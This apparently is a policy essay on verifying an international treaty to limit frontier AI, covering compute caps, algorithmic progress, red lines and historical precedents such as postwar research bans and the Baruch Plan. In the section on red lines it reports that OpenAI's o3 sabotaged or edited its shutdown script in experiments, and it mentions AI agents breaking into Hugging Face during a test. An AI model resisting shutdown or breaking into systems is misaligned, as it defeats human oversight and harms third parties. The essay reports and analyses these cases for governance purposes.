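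*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits but differs on approval. It lets a developer go ahead if the new agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days, whereas Scher and colleagues require written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. According to a note, 16 chips is twice what the book calls clearly safe, and the introduction describes the numbers as guesses.

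The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit is well below what developers now use to train large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Companies mostly keep the figures for their largest models secret, but outside estimates put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 500 times the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs now exceed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, though this is a projection from an estimate.

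Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The comparison is only partly right, because navies had to scrap battleships, whereas the draft would let companies keep running every model they had already trained. Leading companies would therefore keep their advantage over anyone who had to start under the cap.

Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, with strict limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A higher limit disrupts fewer companies and is easier to check, since only a very large site could break it and inspectors need not look for smaller ones, but it leaves less margin if algorithms improve.

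### How long the limit would last

The draft would allow anyone to keep 16 H100s without monitoring. Each performs 0.989 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit format. At 50 per cent utilisation, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 0.989 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 126 million seconds,

or about four years. Scher and colleagues give two years, because they assume an 8-bit format that doubles the speed. Either way, few people would attempt it. But the same chips would pass the post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> in about five months, or half that in 8-bit. The draft therefore bans something that its own unmonitored clusters could do within a year, and would have to rely on informants and searches to prevent it.

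The four years also assume today's algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, the time on those 16 chips to match what 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves today would be, after three years:

| Yearly improvement | Total after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
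| 2 times | 8 times | 183 days |
| 3 times | 27 times | 54 days |
| 6 times | 216 times | 7 days |

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would after three years achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip. Inspectors would soon have to inspect ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong. This is their main reason for proposing restrictions on research as well.

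The yearly rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of two to six times a year, and Scher and colleagues use three. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate of 22,000 times in a decade, or about 2.7 times a year, and finds that the gain depends heavily on scale. For models trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, it may have been just 20 times over the decade, or 1.35 times a year. If larger runs benefit most from new methods, a cap would slow progress by more than the lost compute alone suggests. This helps the draft only a little, because its cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a hundred million times larger than 10<sup>16</sup>.

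The method of measurement also affects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an earlier model's performance with less compute. Such pairs can be very misleading. If the second model appeared a month after the first and used a fifth of the compute, simple extrapolation would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

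Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress that averages threefold a year may therefore come as several slow years followed by a jump. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed schedule could be too strict for years and then suddenly far too lax.

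### What a cap on training misses

Models can also improve after their main training, much as warheads grew under the test ban without larger tests. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. Both methods use compute for inference (running a finished model), which a cap on training compute does not count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that samples repeatedly. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a since-revoked US order required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>, but neither threshold counts inference.

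The draft's separate limit on post-training covers some of this. But according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, a very small amount of extra training can teach a model to use inference well and bring large gains. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, to pass on much of the ability without repeating the original run.

Scher and colleagues accept that once a dangerous model exists, a treaty would have to control its use as well as training, which would require more invasive checks. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgment looks less sound after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A training cap adopted now would not stop anyone from running the model behind those agents.

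### Red lines

The alternative is to limit what AI systems can do, or what they actually do. Supporters call such limits red lines. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

Red lines have a clear advantage over compute limits because they target the danger directly. They still apply when algorithms improve, and they cover abilities that come from inference or post-training. They also would not restrict a large but harmless model. A government may find it easier to renounce self-copying AI than to accept a limit on its whole AI industry.

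Capabilities are hard to measure. Developers can test for one only after a model has at least partly acquired it, and a failed attempt to draw it out doesn't prove that it is absent. Results can also depend on small details of the test. Dodge and Hochberg report an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, on whether OpenAI's o3 model would interfere with its own shutdown. With no instruction about shutdown, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still avoided it in 7 of 100 runs by editing the script. A treaty against AI that resists shutdown would have to specify which test counts and how many failures amount to a breach. Schwarzhoff raised similar objections about a rifle's rate of fire.

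A red line on behaviour, such as a ban on autonomous cyberattacks, doesn't require predictions, but a breach becomes apparent only after the attack. That delay may be tolerable for harms a society can repair. Such a red line is a poor safeguard if, as Scher and colleagues fear, society might not recover from the first serious breach.

The two kinds of limit can work together. Regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine before and during training, and use tests to decide whether a developer may continue. Parts of the Scher draft already work this way, since its technical body could pause a permitted run that showed worrying abilities. Ansari also treats training thresholds as a useful first screen, but not sufficient alone. A combined system would still need a compute threshold, though, and somebody would have to keep updating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*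 (2026) criticises the EU's threshold for staying the same while frontier training compute doubled about every six months. It took more than two years after the Salisbury attack for Novichok agents to be added to the chemical convention's lists. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall ninefold in two years.

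## Limits on research itself

Scher and colleagues propose reinforcing their cap on training compute with limits on AI research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Governments have limited research much less often than weapons. A few people can make the discovery behind a weapon without the factories and test ranges that a weapons programme needs. In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in a few typed pages that an atomic bomb was feasible, and an inspector would have found only paper. The same research can also serve different ends. A laboratory studying how anthrax resists antibiotics may want a treatment or a weapon, and its early experiments could be the same either way. Inspectors also can't destroy a result as they can a missile, because the person who found it still knows it.

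### Germany and Iraq

Victors in war have imposed the strictest limits on research. In April 1946 the Allied Control Council, through which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed occupied Germany, passed a law covering almost all German science. *Law No. 25* (1946) distinguished applied research, which turns knowledge into products and processes, from fundamental research, which looks for new knowledge. It banned applied research on anything mainly military and on a list of subjects. Nuclear physics came first on the list, followed by aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines and ship construction. Research on a second list of subjects needed written permission from the military commander of the zone.

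The Allies allowed most fundamental research, banning only work that was mainly military or that needed installations so large or unusual that military researchers could use them too. The second test resembles a limit on computing power, because inspectors can detect a facility such as a wind tunnel more easily than they can determine what researchers intend.

The zone commander authorised and inspected each institute. The Control Council also required institutes to register their research staff and to report every four months on each problem they studied, its possible uses and who paid for the work. The reports had to contain enough data for an expert to check the results. The Control Council allowed courts to punish serious offences with death or hard labour for life.

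German institutes filed the required reports, and the CIA's *Research Establishments* describes a complete set from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. But the occupiers soon doubted the policy. Stamm-Kuhlmann, in *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration*, quotes a British cabinet paper of November 1945 that proposed controls only on named dangerous fields and "free play" for the rest. Hall (2019), in *Pushed into Pragmatism*, shows that the cost of the occupation and fear of the Soviet Union then pushed British officials towards rebuilding German science. By November 1946 one of them was promoting British research contracts for German firms, partly to keep German scientists out of "subversive channels". The Allies were also competing to recruit those scientists for their own weapons programmes.

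When West Germany gained its own government in 1949, the Allies kept their powers over disarmament and "related fields of scientific research", according to the occupation terms in the Federal Register (1949). A July 1951 letter in the files of the CIA (1951) reports a professor's worry that German science would be hard to control after a peace treaty, because the new constitution guaranteed freedom of research. The American Institute of Physics' *Reviving German Science* dates the end of the restrictions on nuclear fission research to 1955, when West Germany became sovereign. *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation* says the ban on building reactors was expressly lifted in January 1960. By 1965, West Germany was a leading exporter of nuclear technology. The ban had delayed the work, but the country still had its physicists, and Werner Heisenberg had spent much of the time lobbying to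 restart it. West Germany never built a nuclear weapon, though by 1955 it had also promised its allies not to.

Iraq came under a similar regime after the Gulf War. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* covered "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities" for chemical and biological weapons, and applied a comparable rule to nuclear weapons. Iraq had to declare what it held within 15 days. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, could inspect the declared sites and any others it chose, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear work. Sanctions on Iraq's exports would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming.

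Iraq at first denied having had an offensive biological programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists. According to a chronology published by CBW Events, a 1994 report cleared the Al Hakam plant because it lacked the right containment facilities, and concluded that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities. That autumn UNSCOM tried to account for all the equipment and growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. The results strengthened its suspicion that Al Hakam made biological weapons, and inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. In 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. It also handed over a large cache of documents after the head of its weapons industry, Hussein Kamel, defected in August. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam the following year.

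The inspectors acknowledged in their final reports, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), that Iraq had "very substantially misled" them for four years. In 1998 they decided to concentrate on missing weapons and set aside full verification of research. They had wider powers than any voluntary treaty is likely to grant, and they still found purchases easier to trace than ideas. Even the Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, could not determine the purpose of some later research. It found work on bacteria and growth media that raised concerns, but no direct evidence that Iraq had used the media to produce anthrax after 1991.

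### Limits that states accepted

No major power has agreed to anything so broad. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority a monopoly on atomic-weapons research. States have accepted narrower limits, usually on a material or piece of equipment that the research needs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows research on nerve agents, because armies need samples to test masks and antidotes, but it limits the amounts. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents, and may use them only for research, medicine or protection. Each government approves its own laboratories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the declared ones. A state that produces more than small amounts must do so in a single facility with reaction vessels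 of at most 100 litres each.

A state need not declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medical or other research. The lethal dose of the nerve agent VX is about 10 milligrams on the skin, so 100 grams is enough for about 10,000 doses. The rule makes it difficult to build an arsenal, but it barely restricts what chemists can learn. It also depends on states making honest declarations. The Novichok agents came from a secret Soviet programme that Russia never declared, so visits to declared laboratories could not have exposed it.

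Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers is closer to a limit on AI because it banned a use of software. Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also gave up explosively driven neutron sources, which can start a nuclear chain reaction. It could have certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras only if a joint commission of the parties approved them for non-nuclear purposes and their use was monitored.

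Nobody settled who would check Section T's ban on computer models. In 2017 the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, said his agency's tools for verifying the section were limited, while Russia disputed that the agency had any role there. A simulation can run on ordinary computers in an ordinary office, and inspectors would need a reason to visit it. In 2024 Axios reported that American and Israeli intelligence agencies were examining computer modelling by Iranian scientists, and that the purpose of the modelling was unclear. The United States had left the agreement in 2018, and Iran declared it over in October 2025. The ban at least made the modelling itself a breach, so an accuser with good intelligence would not have had to prove that Iran was building a bomb.

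Smallpox research is under closer supervision. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over, and the remaining samples are now kept at two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk. A WHO committee reviews each proposal to work with the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both sites. WHO's member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the remaining virus. Meanwhile, the research has helped produce antiviral drugs and safer vaccines.

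The arrangement rests on recommendations, not a treaty, and it has had failures. The Soviet Union secretly developed smallpox as a weapon while supporting the eradication campaign. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room near Washington. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments bought by mail for about $100,000. Controlling the two freezers offers less protection if a laboratory can make smallpox from its published genetic sequence. Limits on AI research face the same difficulty, because most results are already public.

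### Promises without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban does not mention research. A British draft of 1969 would also have prohibited research aimed at producing weapons, but negotiators dropped this because work on a vaccine or a weapon can begin the same way. Each government therefore approves and checks its own research. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001.

The gap allows disputes even about open societies. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. American officials called the work defensive. Some arms control experts thought building the bomblet broke the treaty, and there was no inspectorate to settle the dispute.

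States also failed to agree on a treaty banning the cloning of human babies, although nearly all of them opposed such cloning. France and Germany proposed the treaty in 2001, but the United States and others wanted it to ban cloning embryos for medical research too, and the two groups could not compromise. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asked states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it and continued to license research on cloned embryos. A treaty limited to cloning babies might have passed. Supporters of an AI treaty could make the same mistake by adding every application they dislike to a limit on superintelligence.

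Scientists sometimes restrict their own research before governments do. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. Scher and colleagues note that these rules still prohibited some work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and they see the conference as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily.

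This only weakly supports a long ban on AI research. The biologists expected to resume work within months, and many relied on public funders who could make the rules a condition of their grants. Frontier AI researchers, by contrast, mostly work for competing companies. The Asilomar rules also had no effect on secret programmes, and the Soviet Union was by then using the new genetics to develop weapons.

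Rules on gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible to study it, are still unsettled. In 2012, influenza researchers paused some experiments for a year after two teams had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The US government withheld funding for similar work from 2014 to 2017. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy, and they missed his 120-day deadline. No treaty deals with this research specifically, and a funding rule in one country has little effect on laboratories in another.

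Mirror life may be easier to restrict because it does not exist yet. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should do so without strong evidence of safety. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. No binding international rule supports their request, but no company would lose a product if everyone agreed to it. Frontier AI, by contrast, was already a large industry by the time anyone drafted a ban on the research behind it.

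### The research ban in the Scher draft

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. It covers better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each activity as prohibited or controlled. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, stop prohibited research and ban anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

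The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, restricting all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and anything that makes frontier AI more efficient to develop or use. Scher and colleagues restrict only work that leads towards superintelligence. This allows more research, but it requires officials to judge where a line of research is going. For example, the transformer first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, which a regulator could reasonably have classified as research on a specific application.

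The draft's list of approved techniques would make hidden research easier to detect. Developers training models with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to use only techniques on the list. Inspectors who found a new algorithm in such a run would treat it as evidence of restricted research.

This would catch people who use a discovery in a monitored run, but a state could collect better algorithms in secret and use them all on the day it left the treaty. The 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could also finish a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the most the draft allows without approval, in about 15 days (a hundredth of the time calculated earlier for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP). A hidden team with one such cluster could do 25 of these experiments a year. The team would make mistakes, because some methods that work in small models fail in large ones and vice versa, but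 it could still learn a good deal.

The draft relies mainly on people to find such a team. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article X would protect whistleblowers, cancel any contract that barred them from speaking out, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues also point to a centre founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, which suggests that a treaty should pay AI researchers as well as monitoring them.

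They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They start with the 2,708 contributors named in the reports on six model families, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the leading developers have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, companies that make AI hardware employ around a million, and people with basic technical knowledge of AI probably number in the millions or tens of millions. The estimate of thousands therefore covers the people who lead the field now and doesn't show how many others could learn to do so during a ban lasting decades.

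### When AI does the research

Whistleblowing depends on the number of people who know the secret. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | over 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |

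These percentages are illustrative, and people in a secret project don't decide independently whether to expose it, since its leaders choose them for loyalty and they influence each other. But the pattern probably holds. A project that needs 500 researchers is hard to keep secret. If AI systems let ten people do the same work, whistleblowers become a poor safeguard. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the project, the chance of detection falls just below the 11 per cent that deterred even the patient government in the earlier example.

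By 2026 AI companies were reporting that their models did part of their research. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

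Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. For now, AI seems to replace research labour more readily than judgement. A secret project would still need good researchers, though perhaps not many, and the draft's headcount becomes a worse measure each year of how much research a state can do.

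Because the draft leaves today's models in use, someone could ask a permitted model, on permitted chips, to design a better training algorithm, and monitors looking only for large training runs would miss it. Scher and colleagues point out that many companies already screen users' requests, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons. Screening for AI research would be harder because ordinary programming looks much like it, and no company can screen requests to an open model running on a private cluster. A treaty signed now would need to require logging and auditing of what models do inside monitored data centres, and some banned research outside them would still go undetected.

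### Freedom, speech and surveillance

Critics can object that a research ban would stop useful work along with dangerous work. Scher and colleagues reply that they see no alternative and that the ban can be narrow. A harder problem is that the ban could also stop safety research. Training models on human preferences began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful. A division that classified research by its effect on capabilities might have prohibited this method, even though the draft is meant to give safety researchers more time.

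In the United States, the ban would also raise a constitutional question. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. This rule is known as "born secret". In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether "born secret" violates the right to free speech. Scher and colleagues admit the matter is unresolved.

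They also mention that the government treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its spread until 1996. That precedent partly weakens their argument, because a federal court ruled the same year that an encryption program's source code was protected speech. They suggest that governments begin by restricting research funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A government can refuse to fund research without much legal risk, but a ban on publishing or teaching it would probably face the strongest challenge in court.

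The third objection is that governments could misuse a system for tracking researchers. The version of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, and would let the agency's head redefine restricted research for 30 days without a vote. Scher and colleagues dropped the monitoring of whereabouts. They concede that the treaty could aid authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse, because superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of it. To limit the danger, they would define the powers narrowly, share control between countries and make the system transparent.

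This answer will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would be accepting surveillance to prevent something they doubt will happen. Scher and colleagues' point that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance doesn't help much either, since many critics object to that surveillance too.

Some of the safeguards would also make the checks less effective. The draft lets a researcher's own government sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but this also lets the government hear everything the researcher says. When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, most of the scientists they approached would not speak without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. A researcher in a secret AI project would have the same reason to keep quiet, and would be safer using the draft's anonymous reporting channel or leaving the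 country before talking.

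## International ownership of dangerous work

All the limits described so far leave the dangerous work with states or companies, and outsiders try to check what they do. In 1946 a group of American advisers proposed that an international body own and run the dangerous atomic plants. Several writers have since proposed similar bodies for frontier AI.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, began preparing American policy for the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. It gave the detailed study to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did most of the drafting. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and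 colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants first looked for an inspection system that could enforce a ban on atomic weapons while each country ran its own atomic industry. After several weeks they agreed unanimously that none would work. Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards atomic power, so a country could get most of the way to one without breaking any rule. Inspectors would have to prove that someone was diverting material from a lawful plant. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students.

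Barnard and colleagues doubted that good people would want to work as inspectors. They also thought an inspectorate that did no research would fall behind, because inspectors can't look for a factory whose working principle they have never heard of. Their main objection was political. If rival countries all ran plants that could be turned to making bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat.

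The consultants' solution depended on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a similar metal, could produce bomb material only with the help of uranium. Whoever controlled the uranium could therefore control the bomb, and the consultants understood that rich deposits were few.

The consultants then divided atomic work into dangerous and non-dangerous activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were obtaining raw materials, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning these into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, operate the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and large reactors, and be the only body allowed to study atomic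 explosives. The consultants wanted it to do this research because an agency that knew less than a potential cheat could not tell which activities were dangerous.

States and companies could do everything else under licence, including using radioactive materials in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually generating power. The Authority would supply their fuel in "denatured" form, mixed with other material that made it useless for bombs until someone separated the two. Its engineers would visit to give technical advice and would also see what was going on.

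The monopoly would make cheating much easier to recognise. If a country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the uranium is for. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, which Barnard and colleagues called a "red light". Where the Authority had no right to enter, they suggested it take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government for access.

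A country might still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and the consultants did not expect UN guards to stop it. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would be obvious and the other countries would have similar plants. Baruch later estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant. Its lead would be at least four years if its rivals had no plants and needed five years to make a bomb, but if they had equivalent plants, it would last only as long as they took to notice and respond. But the plan would also have put several countries within a year of a bomb when only one had been able to build it.

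Some of the technical assumptions were also weak. Within two weeks of publication, public questions about denaturing had led General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, to convene scientists to assess it, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) states that denaturing of the kind the plan needed is not possible. Uranium also turned out to be more common than people thought, and *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) says this had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s. The plan would have held up better on fusion, though partly by luck. The consultants thought nobody would release energy from light atoms on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered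 it, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how Baruch resented being a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He filled most of his delegation with bankers, and the consultants declined to keep working under him.

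*The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch's speech to the UN commission on 14 June, keeps the Authority and its monopoly on research into explosives but is less strict about ownership. Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and left the treatment of each type of mine to be settled later. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as shifting mining and refining towards private industry.

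Baruch's larger change was to have the treaty fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would give other countries time to act. Baruch also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. He argued that a seized plant could produce a bomb in a year or less, which left too little time for debate.

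That would have been supranational authority over war and peace, even for the great powers. The first reactions to the speech were warm, but Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause may not have been worth fighting for. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that, with or without a vote, the only real sanction against a great power with atomic bombs would have been the threat of war.

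### The Soviet plan and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a much simpler proposal. States would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, each would pass laws within six months with severe penalties for violations. Two committees would then consider how to share scientific information and ensure compliance. Each state would punish offenders on its own territory, and the Security Council veto would remain. *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report in Papers Past, has Gromyko saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no country had the right to refuse a ban until others accepted its whole plan.

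The two governments disagreed most sharply about who should move first. Under the American plan, the Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, then take over mines and plants. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory while the United States was still free to make bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through and lost very little.

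The Soviet order of steps had the opposite fault, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months and then trust that nobody else was building any. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, in August 1945.

Lilienthal's consultants had seen this problem but set it aside, writing that the sequence of steps might decide whether states accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This was a reasonable engineering judgment, but it left the hardest question to the diplomats. Smaller steps taken in turn might have helped. For example, the United States could have surrendered some of its bombs as each Soviet region was surveyed. However, American engineers would still have known how to build more bombs and Soviet engineers would not, so even a balanced schedule would have left the Soviet Union behind until the Authority shared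 its knowledge.

The Soviet position did move a little. Documents from Stalin's papers, described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* for the Wilson Center, show that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned in October 1946 that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The commission's majority wanted stricter terms, and its report, in a passage preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, recommended that no government be able to obstruct inspection, by veto "or otherwise".

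The commission approved the report at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone knew the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, though its abstention in the commission was not a formal veto. Talks continued for nearly three more years. Wu records that in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports, and that the General Assembly let the work stop in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

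### Why the plan failed

Stalin would probably have refused any plan that stopped him from getting a bomb. He had started his own programme before the talks began, and Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko was recalling this forty years later, but it fits what the Soviet government did. Holloway's account for the Wilson Center suggests that Moscow used the talks mainly to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly.

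Some American officials weren't very keen on an agreement either. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need one or two decades to build a bomb, so he saw little reason to hurry. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) quotes Baruch as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. But the consultants who wrote the original plan seem to have believed in it, and a country can make a sincere offer while setting terms that protect it if the other side refuses.

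Secrecy made both sides more suspicious. The United States and Britain had hidden the bomb project from their Soviet ally, whose spies had found out about it anyway. During the negotiations, the United States asked other countries to judge its plan while disclosing only some of the technical facts behind it. For that reason, the Soviet delegate on the scientific committee called the committee's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional". Acheson's committee had estimated that the information needed for the talks might save an advanced country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme, so disclosure did carry a risk for the United States.

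In 1948, Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the Baruch Plan had failed, but not the whole reason. According to Summerscales, he also blamed the American government for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly, and called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. This seems right, so removing Baruch's veto clause would probably not have saved the plan, since the Soviet refusal was likely enough by itself to defeat it. Later negotiators can still learn the most from the order of steps, because it would have been a serious obstacle even between two governments that both wanted a deal.

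### What Zaidi and Dafoe take from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study to find lessons for technologies such as AI. They are struck that a proposal as radical as having a UN body own the world's uranium became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. They attribute this to a frightening new weapon, a recent war that had discredited ordinary politics, and scientists who campaigned well. The plan's supporters also had very different motives, and it perhaps could not have become policy without hawks such as Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe found little grand strategy among officials, who mostly muddled through with poor information and concern for domestic politics.

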